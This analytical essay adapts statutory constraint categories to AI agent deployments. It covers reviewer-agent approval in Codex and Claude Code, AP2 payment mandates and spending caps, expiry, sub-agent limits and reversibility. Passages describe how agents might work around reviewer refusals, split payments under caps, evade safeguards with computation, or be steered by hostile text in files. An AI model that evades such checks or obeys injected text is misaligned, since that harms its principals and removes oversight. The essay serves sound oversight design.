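Codex normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. It must request approval to act outside those limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, requests go to the user by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends them to a second Codex agent instead.

The reviewer receives a shortened record of the conversation, the relevant tool calls with their results, and the exact request. It does not see the main agent's private reasoning. It allows or refuses the action and gives a reason. After a refusal, Codex instructs the main agent not to work around the decision to get the same result, but either to find a materially safer way or to stop and ask the user. The turn ends after three refusals in a row, or ten among its last fifty reviews.

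This review counts as approval by another body because a refusal blocks the action. The action also does not run if the review fails or times out. The user can override a refusal for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again if the policy does not let users overrule the reviewer.

The near miss involves pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that other people can review before they are merged into the program. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. By default, it blocks Claude from merging a pull request that no human has approved and from approving its own. A deployment with the first rule is coded yes for this category. It would be coded no if Claude could satisfy that rule by approving its own work, because there would be no second decision-maker. A fixed ban on a command is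 also coded no, because nobody makes a decision when it applies.

In both products, the reviewer comes from the company that made the agent. Anthropic's default reviewer is its own Claude Sonnet 5, and if that model is unavailable, the fallback can be the same model that is doing the work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) says that "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf", so it might seem odd to call this approval by another body.

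Under the statutory question, approval by another executive agency counted even though both agencies may answer to the same President, so a common superior did not disqualify the approver. By analogy, the coder should answer yes if the reviewer runs separately from the acting agent, has its own task and can stop the action. The coder should also record who made the reviewer and which model it uses.

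OpenAI says it separates the reviewer from the main agent because it optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. The separation may well reduce that source of error, but it does little about mistakes that both models are prone to make, such as taking a forged invoice for a genuine one.

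The two companies also give the reviewer different information. Claude Code removes the results of tool calls from its own review requests, so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot manipulate the reviewer directly. OpenAI's reviewer receives tool results, which give it more evidence but also expose it to such text. If a payment agent used Anthropic's design, its reviewer would receive the proposed transfer but not the invoice.

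### When a reviewer replaces the user

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026. A later version extended this default to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The change shows a problem with counting categories.

In Manual mode, the user approves actions and there is no second reviewer, so only one of the two approval categories is present. In auto mode both are present, because a second reviewer handles most of the actions that need a check and the user must still approve a few, such as deleting the home folder. Moving from Manual to auto mode therefore raises the constraint ratio f by one fourteenth. If the delegation ratio r is 0.7 and there are no other constraints, the discretion index falls from 0.65 to 0.60.

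By this measure the agent has lost discretion, although a person now approves far fewer of its actions. OpenAI reports that with the equivalent setting in Codex, the agent stops for a person roughly 200 times less often. The lower index could still be right if users had been accepting prompts without reading them, but a count of categories cannot show whether they were. The coding sheet should at least list which capability items need a person's consent and which need only the reviewer's.

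### Advice that does not bind

Under a consultation duty, the agent or the software around it submits the matter to an adviser before a specified action. The agent must receive the adviser's opinion before it proceeds, but it does not have to follow that opinion.

Claude Code has something close to this for subagents, which are additional agents that take on part of a task. In auto mode, the reviewer checks a subagent's work and final report before the main agent reads the report. If the reviewer finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a security warning at the top. This counts as an instance because the main agent has to receive the warning but can use the report anyway. It is a rather weak one because the warning concerns information the agent is about to use, not a particular action it is about to take.

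Letting an agent ask questions does not create a duty to consult, because the agent is free not to ask. In auto mode, for example, Anthropic encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the user's prompt explicitly relies on it. The coder would record a no if the furniture maker told its agent that it can always ask the bookkeeper, and a yes if it told the agent to ask the bookkeeper about every invoice that does not match the order. If the payment could not go out until the bookkeeper agreed, the coder should count the exchange as approval by another employee and not also as consultation.

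### Notice to the people affected

None of the approval rules in Claude Code and Codex described so far gives a hearing to anyone outside the user's organisation, so the example of a rule coded "yes" is hypothetical. Suppose the furniture maker's agent intends to deduct 300 euros from a bill because two chairs are missing. Its deployment requires it to tell the supplier the amount and the reason, wait until Friday, and deal with any reply before it pays the reduced sum. The supplier gets notice of a specific action and a chance to object while the objection can still change the result, though it has no veto.

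A plan that the agent shows only to the user does not qualify, because the user is the principal. A message telling the supplier that it is dealing with an AI system does not qualify either, because it leaves out what the agent is about to do. Even this kind of disclosure is uncommon. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of the 30 agents, and business platforms generally leave disclosure to their customers. These figures cover only whether agents identify themselves, so some deployments may still have a duty to hear objections.

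Pull requests come closer to a hearing, because colleagues can see and criticise a change before it takes effect. But a rule that one human must approve the request doesn't give the software's users a hearing, so the coder should record it only as approval by another person.

Some agents affect only their owner, such as one that tidies a private photo collection. The coder should still answer no and keep fourteen as the denominator, as Epstein and O'Halloran did for every law. Otherwise two deployments with the same constraints could have different ratios just because one coder thought more categories were relevant.

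### Prescribed ways of working

Every agent has instructions of some sort, so a loose test would count every agent as having a prescribed way of working. Since agents have no common baseline like the Administrative Procedure Act, the proposed test includes steps built in by the vendor, provided the agent could otherwise skip them, and coders mark these steps as defaults. If coders left defaults out, an agent with strict built-in checks would score the same as one with none.

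In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, the agent may propose a command that would discard any changes the user has not yet saved to the project's history. Claude Code then runs a status check and shows the reviewer whether there are any such changes before the reviewer decides. The agent cannot skip this step, so the control is enforced.

In plan mode, the agent must study the project and write a plan, and it cannot edit the code until the user approves that plan. This requires both a set order of work and an approval, so the coder should tick both categories. In an interactive terminal session where the user has enabled the option to bypass permission checks, however, the agent is still instructed to plan first, but Claude Code does not block its edits, so plan mode is only an instructed control.

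OpenAI recommends that Codex users keep the agent's changes on a separate branch of the project, run targeted checks and review the differences. These are sensible habits for people, but they don't count as a required procedure for the agent because nothing in the deployment makes the agent follow them. If a user writes "run the tests before every change to the payment code" into the agent's instructions, that does count.

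The coder must also distinguish procedures from decisions the principal has already made. IMDA points out that an agent with a detailed operating procedure has fewer decisions to make at each stage. "Compare each invoice with the purchase order before paying" prescribes a step, while "pay only if the two amounts match to the cent" also determines the outcome. The coder should count the second instruction only as a reduction in the delegation ratio, to avoid the double counting seen in the European directives on nurses.

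### Standing approvals

Many approval prompts let the user agree to a whole class of actions at once. In Claude Code, for example, a user can write a rule that always allows the command for running a project's tests, and nobody then reviews the individual runs. This standing approval is better understood as part of the original grant of authority. Similarly, if a law approved in advance every regulation an agency might later make on a subject, Congress would be delegating authority, and the coder would not record a requirement for congressional approval. Under the proposed rule, a capability item with a standing approval counts as having no gate.

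Suppose the furniture firm's payment agent has ten capability items, and the manager must approve the four that involve spending. If the manager gives standing approval for three of those four, the constraint ratio stays the same because one gate is left, but the share of capability items with a gate falls from 4/10 to 1/10.

OpenAI warns that broad rules, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python", often remove the boundary the reviewer is supposed to enforce. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends comparable rules and keeps narrow ones. Permission to run any Python program is in effect permission to do almost anything the computer allows, so the coder should record the class of actions a rule allows instead of the user's wording.

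Auto mode treats approvals in conversation more strictly. The user has to name the action and the specific detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers that action once, so it counts as fresh consent. Approval of a plan falls in between, because the user agrees to a described piece of work and the agent may then make many edits without a further prompt. It should count as a gate on the plan, with a note that individual edits have no gate unless the user chooses to approve them one at a time.

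### Gates that someone can switch off

A control can count as a constraint even if the user can turn it off, because it binds the agent while it is on. A Claude Code user can leave Manual mode with a keystroke, and a Codex user can turn off approval prompts altogether. Congress can likewise repeal any constraint it has placed on an agency, but Epstein and O'Halloran still counted the constraint while it was in the law.

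A gate matters more when someone other than the principal controls whether it is on. In a company, the principal is the company and the user is an employee. Anthropic lets administrators disable auto mode and the mode that bypasses permission checks, and OpenAI lets them restrict who or what may review requests. OpenAI uses central settings to limit its own staff to the two sandboxed modes of Codex. The coder should therefore record the setting in force on a stated date and who can change it. If the agent can turn off the gate, the coder should answer no. Both developers guard against this. Codex cannot write to its own configuration folder in the default sandbox, and the reviewer in Claude Code blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to its own interface.

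The date is necessary because the vendor can change the setting too. When Anthropic changed the default from Manual to auto mode, users who had never chosen a mode moved to auto mode and received a notice. A gate can also disappear without anyone switching it off. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer in auto mode will block deployment. But it takes this limit from the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a rule that denies the action.

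### Decisions that companies keep for people

The companies that build the most capable agents also use them to develop new models, but they reserve some decisions for people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between handing over the work, the review of the work, and the decisions about what to do. It finds that companies have handed over decisions the least. Senior staff such as chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, including those on costly training runs, the release of a model and any weakening of the oversight of agents. This finding depends on what the companies have chosen to publish, and each company reports by its own measures.

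The coding of a reserved decision, such as releasing a model, depends on what the agent is able to do. If the agent has no means of releasing a model, release is not one of its capability items, so there is no constraint to record. If the agent can prepare and start a release, subject to an executive's consent, release is a capability item with an approval gate.

A third arrangement, in which a person approves an action based on information an agent has selected or summarised, is harder to code. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents already summarise, filter and analyse the results of safety tests, so the executive who authorises a release may be relying on material that agents selected. The same could happen in the furniture firm if the manager approves payments from the agent's own summary, where a forged invoice looks the same as a genuine one. Coders should still enter "yes" for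 the gate, but they should also record whether the approver sees the invoice or only the agent's account of it.

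## Agent controls that fix limits in advance

A limit fixed in advance takes up someone's time once, while an approval gate does so every time the agent tries to act. Four of the fourteen categories fix limits in advance: spending limits, time limits, limits on appointments, and exemptions. Congress used each of them far more often than it required approval.

In the table below, the questions about deployments are again new proposals. The last column gives a similar-looking control that should get a no.

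| Category | Question about a law | Proposed question about a deployment | Does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | Does the law set a maximum on what the agency can allocate to an activity? | Has someone set in advance a total that the agent's use of money or computation cannot pass in a stated period, however many payments, payees or sub-agents it uses? | A maximum for each payment, with no limit on the number of payments |
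| Time limits | Does any of the delegated authority expire after a fixed period? | Does the agent's authority for at least one kind of action end at a set time unless a person grants it again? | A deadline for finishing a task |
| Appointment power limits | Does the law restrict executive appointments beyond the usual need for the Senate's consent? | Does the deployment restrict which other agents or models the agent may enlist, or how much of its authority it may pass to them? | The firm's own choice of a model for the agent |
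| Exemptions | Is any group, product or interest exempt from part of the regulation for a given period? | Has the principal excluded particular accounts, files or people from a power that the agent has over others of the same kind? | A tool the agent never received |

### A payment mandate from start to finish

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for letting an agent buy things for a user. Google has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group that will develop it further. Version 0.2 added purchases made while the user is absent. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes this version as a pre-release, so the details may change.

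AP2 records the user's authorisation in two signed documents called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while the Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. If the user will be absent, both begin as "open" mandates, which set conditions. The agent later adds "closed" mandates for one particular purchase. The example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* has these limits:

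| Limit | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Maximum payment | 20,000 cents, or $200 |
| Permitted merchant | Demo Merchant |
| Permitted goods | One pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, women's size 9 |
| Time of issue | 28 April 2026, 02:12:37 UTC |
| Expiry | 28 April 2026, 03:12:37 UTC |
| Permitted agent | The holder of the private key that matches a stated public key |

The user first sees the conditions on a screen that must run without a language model, and approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. The agent then fills a basket, and the merchant signs a checkout for $199. Thirteen seconds after issue, the agent uses its own key to sign a closed mandate for a $199 card payment to Demo Merchant.

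The credential provider, which supplies the card details, checks that 19,900 cents ($199) is within the maximum, that the merchant is on the list and that the payment belongs to the right checkout. It releases a payment token only if all three checks pass, so it would have to refuse a price of $201. The merchant makes similar checks on the goods, and its payment processor confirms that the token matches the checkout. If a merchant can't tell whether its goods meet the user's conditions, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase in person.

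AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary deterministic code to perform all these checks, because it treats an agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker. The cap and the expiry are therefore enforced controls.

How well these limits constrain the agent depends on who checks them. AP2 lets one company play several or all of the roles, so the company that provides the agent could also check its spending. AP2 also forbids the agent to present a second mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one, which prevents it from buying twice on the same authorisation. But this rule is addressed to the agent, so a coder should find out whether the credential provider also refuses a repeat. The units need checking too, because AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, yet one of its short examples gives a maximum of 100.50. If one company writes dollars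 where another reads cents, the cap is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

In ordinary card payments, merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a framework to give them access to this information. Until they have it, a user who sets a $200 limit in the agent's settings and pays with an ordinary card relies on the agent's provider to enforce it, because the card issuer doesn't know about the limit.

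OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, part of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, covers purchases in ChatGPT. OpenAI sends the merchant's payment provider an "allowance" that works once, for one merchant and one checkout, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. All these limits are compulsory, whereas expiry is optional in AP2. In one example from the protocol's *Delegate payment*, the merchant may charge up to $100 before the end of 2025. The payment processor Adyen asks for the same fields in its own version, so a company other than OpenAI holds the limits.

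This maximum mainly limits the merchant, although it resembles a budget cap on the agent. In OpenAI's example, the maximum is the checkout total for a purchase the user has just approved. The allowance stops the merchant, or a thief who has the token, from charging more. It does not narrow what the agent can choose to buy, and it has no field for a total across purchases. The coder should therefore record the user's approval and answer no for a budget cap. The expiry does count as a limit on the agent, because once the token expires, the agent cannot use it to complete even an approved purchase.

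### Caps on money and caps on computation

A spending cap limits how much money a firm can lose through an agent's mistakes. If the furniture maker's agent can pay out at most 20,000 euros a month, the firm cannot lose more than that to false invoices, however many the agent pays.

A cap on computation limits how much work an agent can do, usually by limiting the number of tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes) or the fees for them. Such a cap would stop the agent from rereading a garbled invoice all weekend at the firm's expense. It would do almost nothing to prevent fraud, because a transfer of 50,000 euros requires no more tokens than a transfer of 50.

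An agency's budget can pay for both salaries and grants, so a single statutory limit may cover both effort and effects. For an AI agent, a cap on effort, such as a token limit, and a cap on effects, such as a limit on transfers, are separate settings and often belong to different companies. Either cap gets a yes under the proposed question, but the coder should record which one it is, because otherwise a deployment with only a token limit would look as safe against overpayment as one with a limit on transfers.

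The distinction is less clear for agents whose work is computing. Pistillo and colleagues describe how an agent with authority over research at an AI company might use computation to get better at evading the company's safeguards. A cap on that agent's computation would also limit what it could bring about.

A warning when spending passes 20,000 euros doesn't count as a cap if the next payment still goes through. A rule that a manager must approve larger payments is coded as an approval gate, not a cap.

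The balance of the firm's bank account is harder to classify. Epstein and O'Halloran recorded no constraints in the 1961 appropriation of 500 million dollars for an inter-American aid programme, apparently because they treated the sum as part of the authority that Congress gave and not as a limit on it. By the same reasoning, the balance of the firm's main account is not a cap, but a separate account that the firm fills with 20,000 euros each month, and that the agent cannot overdraw, is a cap because the firm chose the amount to limit the agent.

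The amount of a spending limit is also worth recording, because a yes-or-no question about spending limits leaves it out. *The Constraining Power of the Purse* (Bolton and Thrower, 2015) measures an agency's discretion by the amount of money Congress gives it, weighted by the number of pages of instructions on how to use that money.

### How splitting and renewal empty a cap

Suppose the furniture maker limits each payment to 5,000 euros, and its agent pays a 12,000-euro bill in three instalments of 4,000. The agent may not be trying to evade the limit, since instalments are an obvious way to pay the bill within the rules. But the firm still pays out the full 12,000.

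AP2 limits each payment with an "amount range" and the sum of all payments under the same mandate with a "budget". If a mandate lets the agent pay up to $200 a month, at most twelve times, the agent can spend up to $2,400. But the maximum number of payments is optional. If the user leaves it out, allows payments on demand and sets no budget, the agent can make any number of payments of up to $200 until the mandate expires, if it has an expiry date.

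AP2 does block one kind of splitting. The goods in a checkout must match the mandate's list in full, so the agent cannot spread one list over several checkouts. According to the documentation, any future extension that allowed such splitting would need a way to prevent duplicate orders.

An agent can also split its spending across payees. A limit of 1,000 euros for each of forty suppliers still allows 40,000 in total. Dakota, a vendor of payment software for agents, therefore offers caps on both payments to each payee and total payments, and reports how much of each cap remains. It also advises checking the remaining amounts before scheduling a payment. Otherwise, the software may not refuse an over-budget payment until the due date, leaving the supplier unpaid.

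The effect of renewing a limit is harder to notice. A cap of 10,000 euros a month allows an agent to spend 10,000 on 31 July and another 10,000 on 1 August. If the bank automatically tops up the agent's account whenever the balance runs low, the balance doesn't limit the agent's total spending.

Even a deliberate change to a limit can reset the count of spending against it. Dakota used to count spending separately for each mandate, and a customer who wanted a different limit had to cancel the old mandate and create a new one. According to Dakota, this "silently gave the agent a fresh budget". If the agent had spent 9,000 of a 10,000 monthly limit and the customer raised the limit to 20,000, the agent could spend 29,000 in total that month. Dakota now lets customers amend the same mandate, and past spending carries over, so the agent in this example would have 11,000 left to spend.

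A total is also harder to enforce than a maximum for each payment, because the checker needs a record of earlier payments. FARIGATE, a small vendor whose software checks AP2 mandates, lists permitted payees, amount ranges and payment dates among the constraints it verifies, but not budgets. A user could sign a mandate with a budget that the software does not check. When FARIGATE cannot perform certain checks, it records them as skipped, never as passed, which is a good practice for coders to copy.

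These cases are why the proposed question refers to a total "however many payments, payees or sub-agents" the agent uses. The three instalments show that the answer is no for the firm's 5,000-euro limit. It is also no for a limit on each supplier, unless the number of suppliers is fixed. The answer is yes for a monthly cap, but the coder should record the amount, the period and how many times the cap renews before the agent's authority expires. With a cap of 10,000 euros a month and authority that lasts a year, the firm could lose 120,000 euros. Without an expiry, the loss over the life of the deployment has no fixed limit. The sheet should also include a question about whether earlier spending still counts after someone replaces the limit.

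### Expiry of authority

In the statutory list, time limits are sunset clauses, which end authority unless Congress renews it. The equivalent for an agent is a credential, session or mandate that expires at a set time. AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs to complete its task.

Unlike an expiry, a deadline doesn't stop the agent from acting once it passes. If the furniture maker tells its agent to pay a bill by Friday, the agent can still pay on Saturday, though late. AP2 also lets the user set a range of dates for the payment itself, such as 31 March to 30 April 2026. This range counts as an expiry rather than a deadline because a payment dated 1 May would fail the check.

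*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* distinguishes a mandate that stands over time from one that ends with a task. Even a mandate that ends with a task has no set end time, since an agent that never finishes keeps its authority. A standing mandate needs an expiry date most, because without one it continues until someone remembers to revoke it.

Coders also have to check what happens when a time limit expires. An access token might last one hour, after which the agent's software obtains a new one without anyone's approval. The expiry limits a thief who has stolen the token but not the agent, so coders answer "no" to whether the agent has a time limit. They answer "yes" if a person has to log in again.

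A shopping agent with a hundred one-hour mandates gets a single yes for time limits, just as Bolton and Thrower observe that a law with a hundred time limits does. Constraint frequency would count all the mandates, but the coder would also have to decide whether a hundred mandates of the same kind are one capability item or a hundred.

### Limits on sub-agents

Congress sometimes restricts whom the President may appoint, because the appointee will exercise the authority the law grants. An agent makes a similar choice when it picks another agent to do part of its work. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* notes that whoever assigns a subtask in such a chain may not be the principal. The sub-agent may therefore take its instructions from an agent that has made a mistake, such as misreading an invoice.

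A deployment can restrict whom the agent enlists, for example through a list of approved agents or models, or what authority the agent passes on. The furniture maker might let its agent give invoices to a sub-agent that reads documents but has no access to the bank. A forged invoice could still lead the sub-agent to write a wrong summary, but text hidden in it could not make the sub-agent send money.

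The rule that a sub-agent should never have more authority than the agent that appoints it works for permissions but is not enough for budgets. If the payment agent has 5,000 euros to spend and gives each of ten sub-agents the same limit, none of them has more authority than it does, but together they can spend 50,000. Either the agent must divide its budget among them, or all their spending must count toward the same running total. Bolton and Thrower recount that the Revenue and Expenditure Control Act of 1968 similarly capped the total number of federal civilian employees and let the director of the Bureau of the Budget move vacancies from one agency to another.

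AP2 has one control that meets the proposed test. An open mandate must contain the agent's public key, and only the holder of the matching private key can use the mandate. A sub-agent with a different key therefore cannot pay on its own. The restriction is fairly weak because the main agent can still sign for whatever the sub-agent proposes.

Leaving something out of a specification does not count as restricting it. AP2 describes passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another as possible in principle but outside its current scope, so it neither allows such delegation under set conditions nor forbids it. Claude Code's review of a subagent's report doesn't count either, because it examines the work without limiting who may do it or with what powers. The furniture maker's decision to run its agent on a particular model is also excluded, because it is the principal's own choice of delegate.

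### Protected objects

An exemption in a statute excuses a group from regulation. The closest equivalent for an agent is an account, file or person that it may not act on. For example, Codex may not change its protected configuration folder, though it can change other files in the project.

Protecting a folder from an agent fits the exemption category only loosely. A folder has no duties to be excused from, and its protection usually has no end date, whereas the statutory question is about exemption for a given period. An exemption is also often a favour to the exempt group, while a firm protects a folder for its own benefit. With both, however, the principal removes particular cases from a power it has otherwise granted. That seems enough to keep the category, but coders should mark it as the weakest match of the four.

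Lists of what an agent may use are hard to code because they resemble exemptions. AP2's constraints include permitted merchants and permitted payment cards, but not forbidden merchants. A list of permitted merchants excludes every other merchant. If that counted as an exemption, almost every agent would have one, so the proposed rule treats such a list as a description of the power itself.

Suppose the furniture maker has forty suppliers and does not want the agent to pay one of them. It can tell the agent to pay any supplier except that one, or to pay only the other thirty-nine, listed by name. Both instructions have the same effect until a new supplier appears, which the agent may pay under the first but not under the second. This rule gives a yes only to the first instruction, which is awkward because the second is stricter.

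Statutes have the same gap. The 1961 aid appropriation barred loans at interest rates that the Inter-American Development Bank considered excessive or that exceeded the legal rate in the borrowing country. Bolton and Thrower point out that this condition narrowed what the programme could do but did not count as a constraint, because it was not procedural. The condition did not lower r either, since every provision of the law delegated authority, so the law kept its discretion index of 1.00. A list of permitted merchants can likewise have no effect on the index. The coder should at least include the list in the wording of the capability item, as in "buy one pair of sneakers from Demo Merchant" and not "buy things".

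### Counting a missing tool once

A firm can also limit its agent by leaving out a tool. If the furniture maker's agent has no means of changing a supplier's bank details, no instruction or forged letter can make it do so directly. This may be the strongest limit in the deployment, but it belongs in the delegation ratio r, not the constraint ratio f.

Suppose the agent has ten capability items, seven of which leave it a substantive choice, and no other constraints. Both r and the discretion index are 0.70. If the firm then removes one of the seven, r falls to 6/9, or about 0.67. If the coder also recorded the missing tool as an exemption, f would rise to 1/14 and the index would fall to 0.62. The coder would then have deducted twice for one change, and the second deduction (about 0.05) would be larger than the first (about 0.03).

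The second deduction would also be the wrong kind, because it would apply to all the authority the agent still has, and removing the power to change bank details doesn't limit how the agent uses the other nine items. Every deployment would also be coded yes, because every agent lacks many tools.

The first deduction has a flaw of its own, because the missing tool also drops out of the denominator. If the firm removed one of the three items that leave the agent no choice, r would rise from 7/10 to 7/9, even though the agent could do less. Anyone comparing two versions of a deployment can avoid this by using the longer list for both and scoring the missing item as no delegation. Removing a tool that involves a choice then lowers r to 6/10, while removing one that involves no choice leaves r at 7/10.

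## Agent controls that work after an action

A forged invoice for 3,000 euros can pass every limit the furniture maker has set. The sum is below the approval threshold and within the monthly cap, and the agent's authority has not expired, so the firm learns of the forgery only after the agent has paid. Five of the fourteen categories cover controls that work after an action. Reporting duties, one of the five, are common in the sampled laws, but Congress used the other four much less often.

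In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for checking agents' actions afterwards. They argue that people can often judge the result of an action more easily than a proposal for it, because seeing what code did is easier than reading it. They compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but concede that the process may matter more for an audit report. Their argument also depends on mistakes being tolerable. A user might accept an agent sending a pizza to the wrong address but still not give it access to their bank account.

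The questions about deployments in this table are new proposals too.

| Category | Question about a law | Proposed question about a deployment | Does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative veto | Can Congress by itself annul an agency regulation after the fact? | Can the principal annul at least one kind of action that goes ahead unless someone objects? | A rollback that only the agent can start |
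| Reporting requirements | Does the law impose specific reporting duties on the agency's rulemaking? | Does the deployment owe the principal a record or summary of what the agent has done? | A log that only the vendor can read |
| Direct oversight | Does the law set out a procedure for someone outside the agency to review its activities? | Must a party that neither runs the agent nor is the agent review its past actions? | A check by the team that operates the agent |
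| Appeals procedures | Does the law give a party harmed by the agency's action a way to appeal? | Can a person harmed by an action contest it before someone with the power to change it? | An explanation that cannot lead to a different result |
| Compensations | Does any group, industry or state receive specific compensation? | Has someone fixed in advance what people receive if the agent's actions cost them money? | A refund that the agent may grant or refuse |

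### When the principal says nothing

An approval gate and a cancellation right can involve the same manager, payment and screen. If the manager does not respond, the payment fails when it needs her approval but stands when she only has a right to cancel it.

Timing is a less reliable test. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) defines a legislative veto as a provision that lets Congress review an executive action and stop it from taking effect, either by voting to disapprove it or by failing to approve it. The definition therefore covers cases where silence lets the action proceed and cases where silence blocks it, which the fourteen categories separate. Claude Code's two-minute countdown before it deletes a home folder is an approval gate, because the deletion is refused if no one responds. A bank queue that holds each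 transfer for a day and then sends it gives the firm a cancellation right, even though the manager can intervene before any money moves.

A simplified calculation shows what the difference can cost. Suppose the agent prepares 100 payments, two of them bad, and the manager has time to check 70, picked at random. She recognises every bad payment she checks. A bad payment that goes out costs 4,000 euros, and a legitimate one that is delayed costs 40 euros in late fees and complaints.

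- Under approval, the 30 payments she never sees stay put. About 29.4 of them are honest, so the delay costs roughly 1,180 euros.
- Under a cancellation right that fully reverses a payment, the 0.6 bad payments she misses on average cost 2,400 euros.
- Under a cancellation right that cannot bring the money back, both bad payments cost the full amount, or 8,000 euros, however many she looks at.

If cancellation works, approval is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)D, where p is the share of bad payments, L is the loss from one of them and D is the cost of delaying an honest one. The share of payments she looks at doesn't matter, because it scales both sides equally. If two payments in a hundred are bad, L has to be more than 49 times D. Here L is 100 times D, which favours approval. A cancellation right will usually be better for edits to a draft catalogue, where undoing a bad edit takes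 a few minutes.

### When a right to cancel is empty

An action is reversible if anyone can in fact undo its effects, regardless of who has the right to. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the principal must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log can meet the first condition but not the other two.

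A file change can meet all three. Suppose a Claude Code agent overwrites the firm's price list. According to Anthropic, the software saves a checkpoint before each prompt from the user, who can later open a menu and restore the files, the conversation or both. This is a documented cancellation right, but it covers only edits Claude makes with its file-editing tools, not changes made through shell commands. Whether rewinding restores the old prices therefore depends on which method the agent used. Rewinding also leaves most subagents' edits in place. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the last 100 checkpoints of a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

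A sent e-mail fails the third condition. If the agent mails one supplier's prices to a competitor, the firm can delete its own copy, but the competitor may already have read the message. By contrast, the user can undo the deletion of an e-mail if the software saves a local copy first, as Patil and colleagues suggest. A capability item called "handle e-mail" would cover both actions despite this difference, which is another reason to list sending and deleting separately.

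A bank transfer fails the second condition, since the firm has a full record of it but cannot take money out of someone else's account. Whether the firm recovers the money depends on the recipient, even if the tool and the amount are identical. A regular supplier whom the agent has paid twice will probably let the firm deduct the excess from the next bill, but a fraudster will have emptied the account.

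Waghmare and Sufi turn such distinctions into a scale, shown here with new examples from the furniture firm:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading an invoice |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded state that no outsider has seen change | Editing the price list after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a bounded cost, to an acceptable equivalent | Paying a regular supplier twice |
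| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Changing who can log in to the accounts |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Mailing one supplier's prices to another |

Under the proposed scale, an agent may act on its own in class R1 and notify the user afterwards. In R2 it should ask or stay within a budget the user has already approved, in R3 it should ask every time, and in R4 it should never act autonomously. The scale therefore relies on cancellation only where it works, and on approval for most other cases.

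They also labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1 (restorable). These are draft labels, produced with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI suggestions, his ratings matched the draft for 75 of 148 tools and were higher for 67. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft put in R1, but he gave only two tools that rating.

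Some of the disagreement was over whether to count people who might have noticed a change, and some was over who would have to carry out the recovery. A coder should therefore record who holds the earlier state, who can restore it and who may have seen the change, because a class number alone doesn't show the assumptions behind it.

### How software undoes an action

The simplest method is a snapshot, a copy of the earlier state. Rollback restores that copy, but it can also erase changes made after the snapshot. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four versions of a text file. An agent edited the file, a second writer then changed a different paragraph, and the researchers restored the snapshot. All four restorations erased the second writer's work. A three-way merge, which compares the original with both later versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the other. When the two edits were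 on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to fix.

Another rollback failure occurred in a software project. A colleague had added a commit (a saved set of changes) on top of the agent's, so the command to undo the most recent commit removed the colleague's from the project's history and left the agent's in place. A useful test of rollback has to check that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there.

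GoEX, the system that Patil and colleagues built to carry out a language model's actions, offers two ways to undo a database change. In the first, the change takes effect at once and the model writes an operation to reverse it. GoEX tests the change and its reversal on a small mock database because copying the real one would take too many resources. In the second, GoEX opens a transaction, which is a group of changes the database treats as provisional, and completes it only when the user approves. Patil and colleagues call both methods "undo", but the test of silence separates them. If the user does nothing, the first change stands, so the user has a cancellation right, while the second stays provisional, so the control is an approval gate.

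A command that looks like the reverse of an action may not undo it correctly. For example, a command that deletes Slack messages might take the number to delete as a setting, so it does not automatically undo the sending of one message. GoEX keeps a table of reverse calls that have worked, and aims for the model to get each one wrong at most once. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves.

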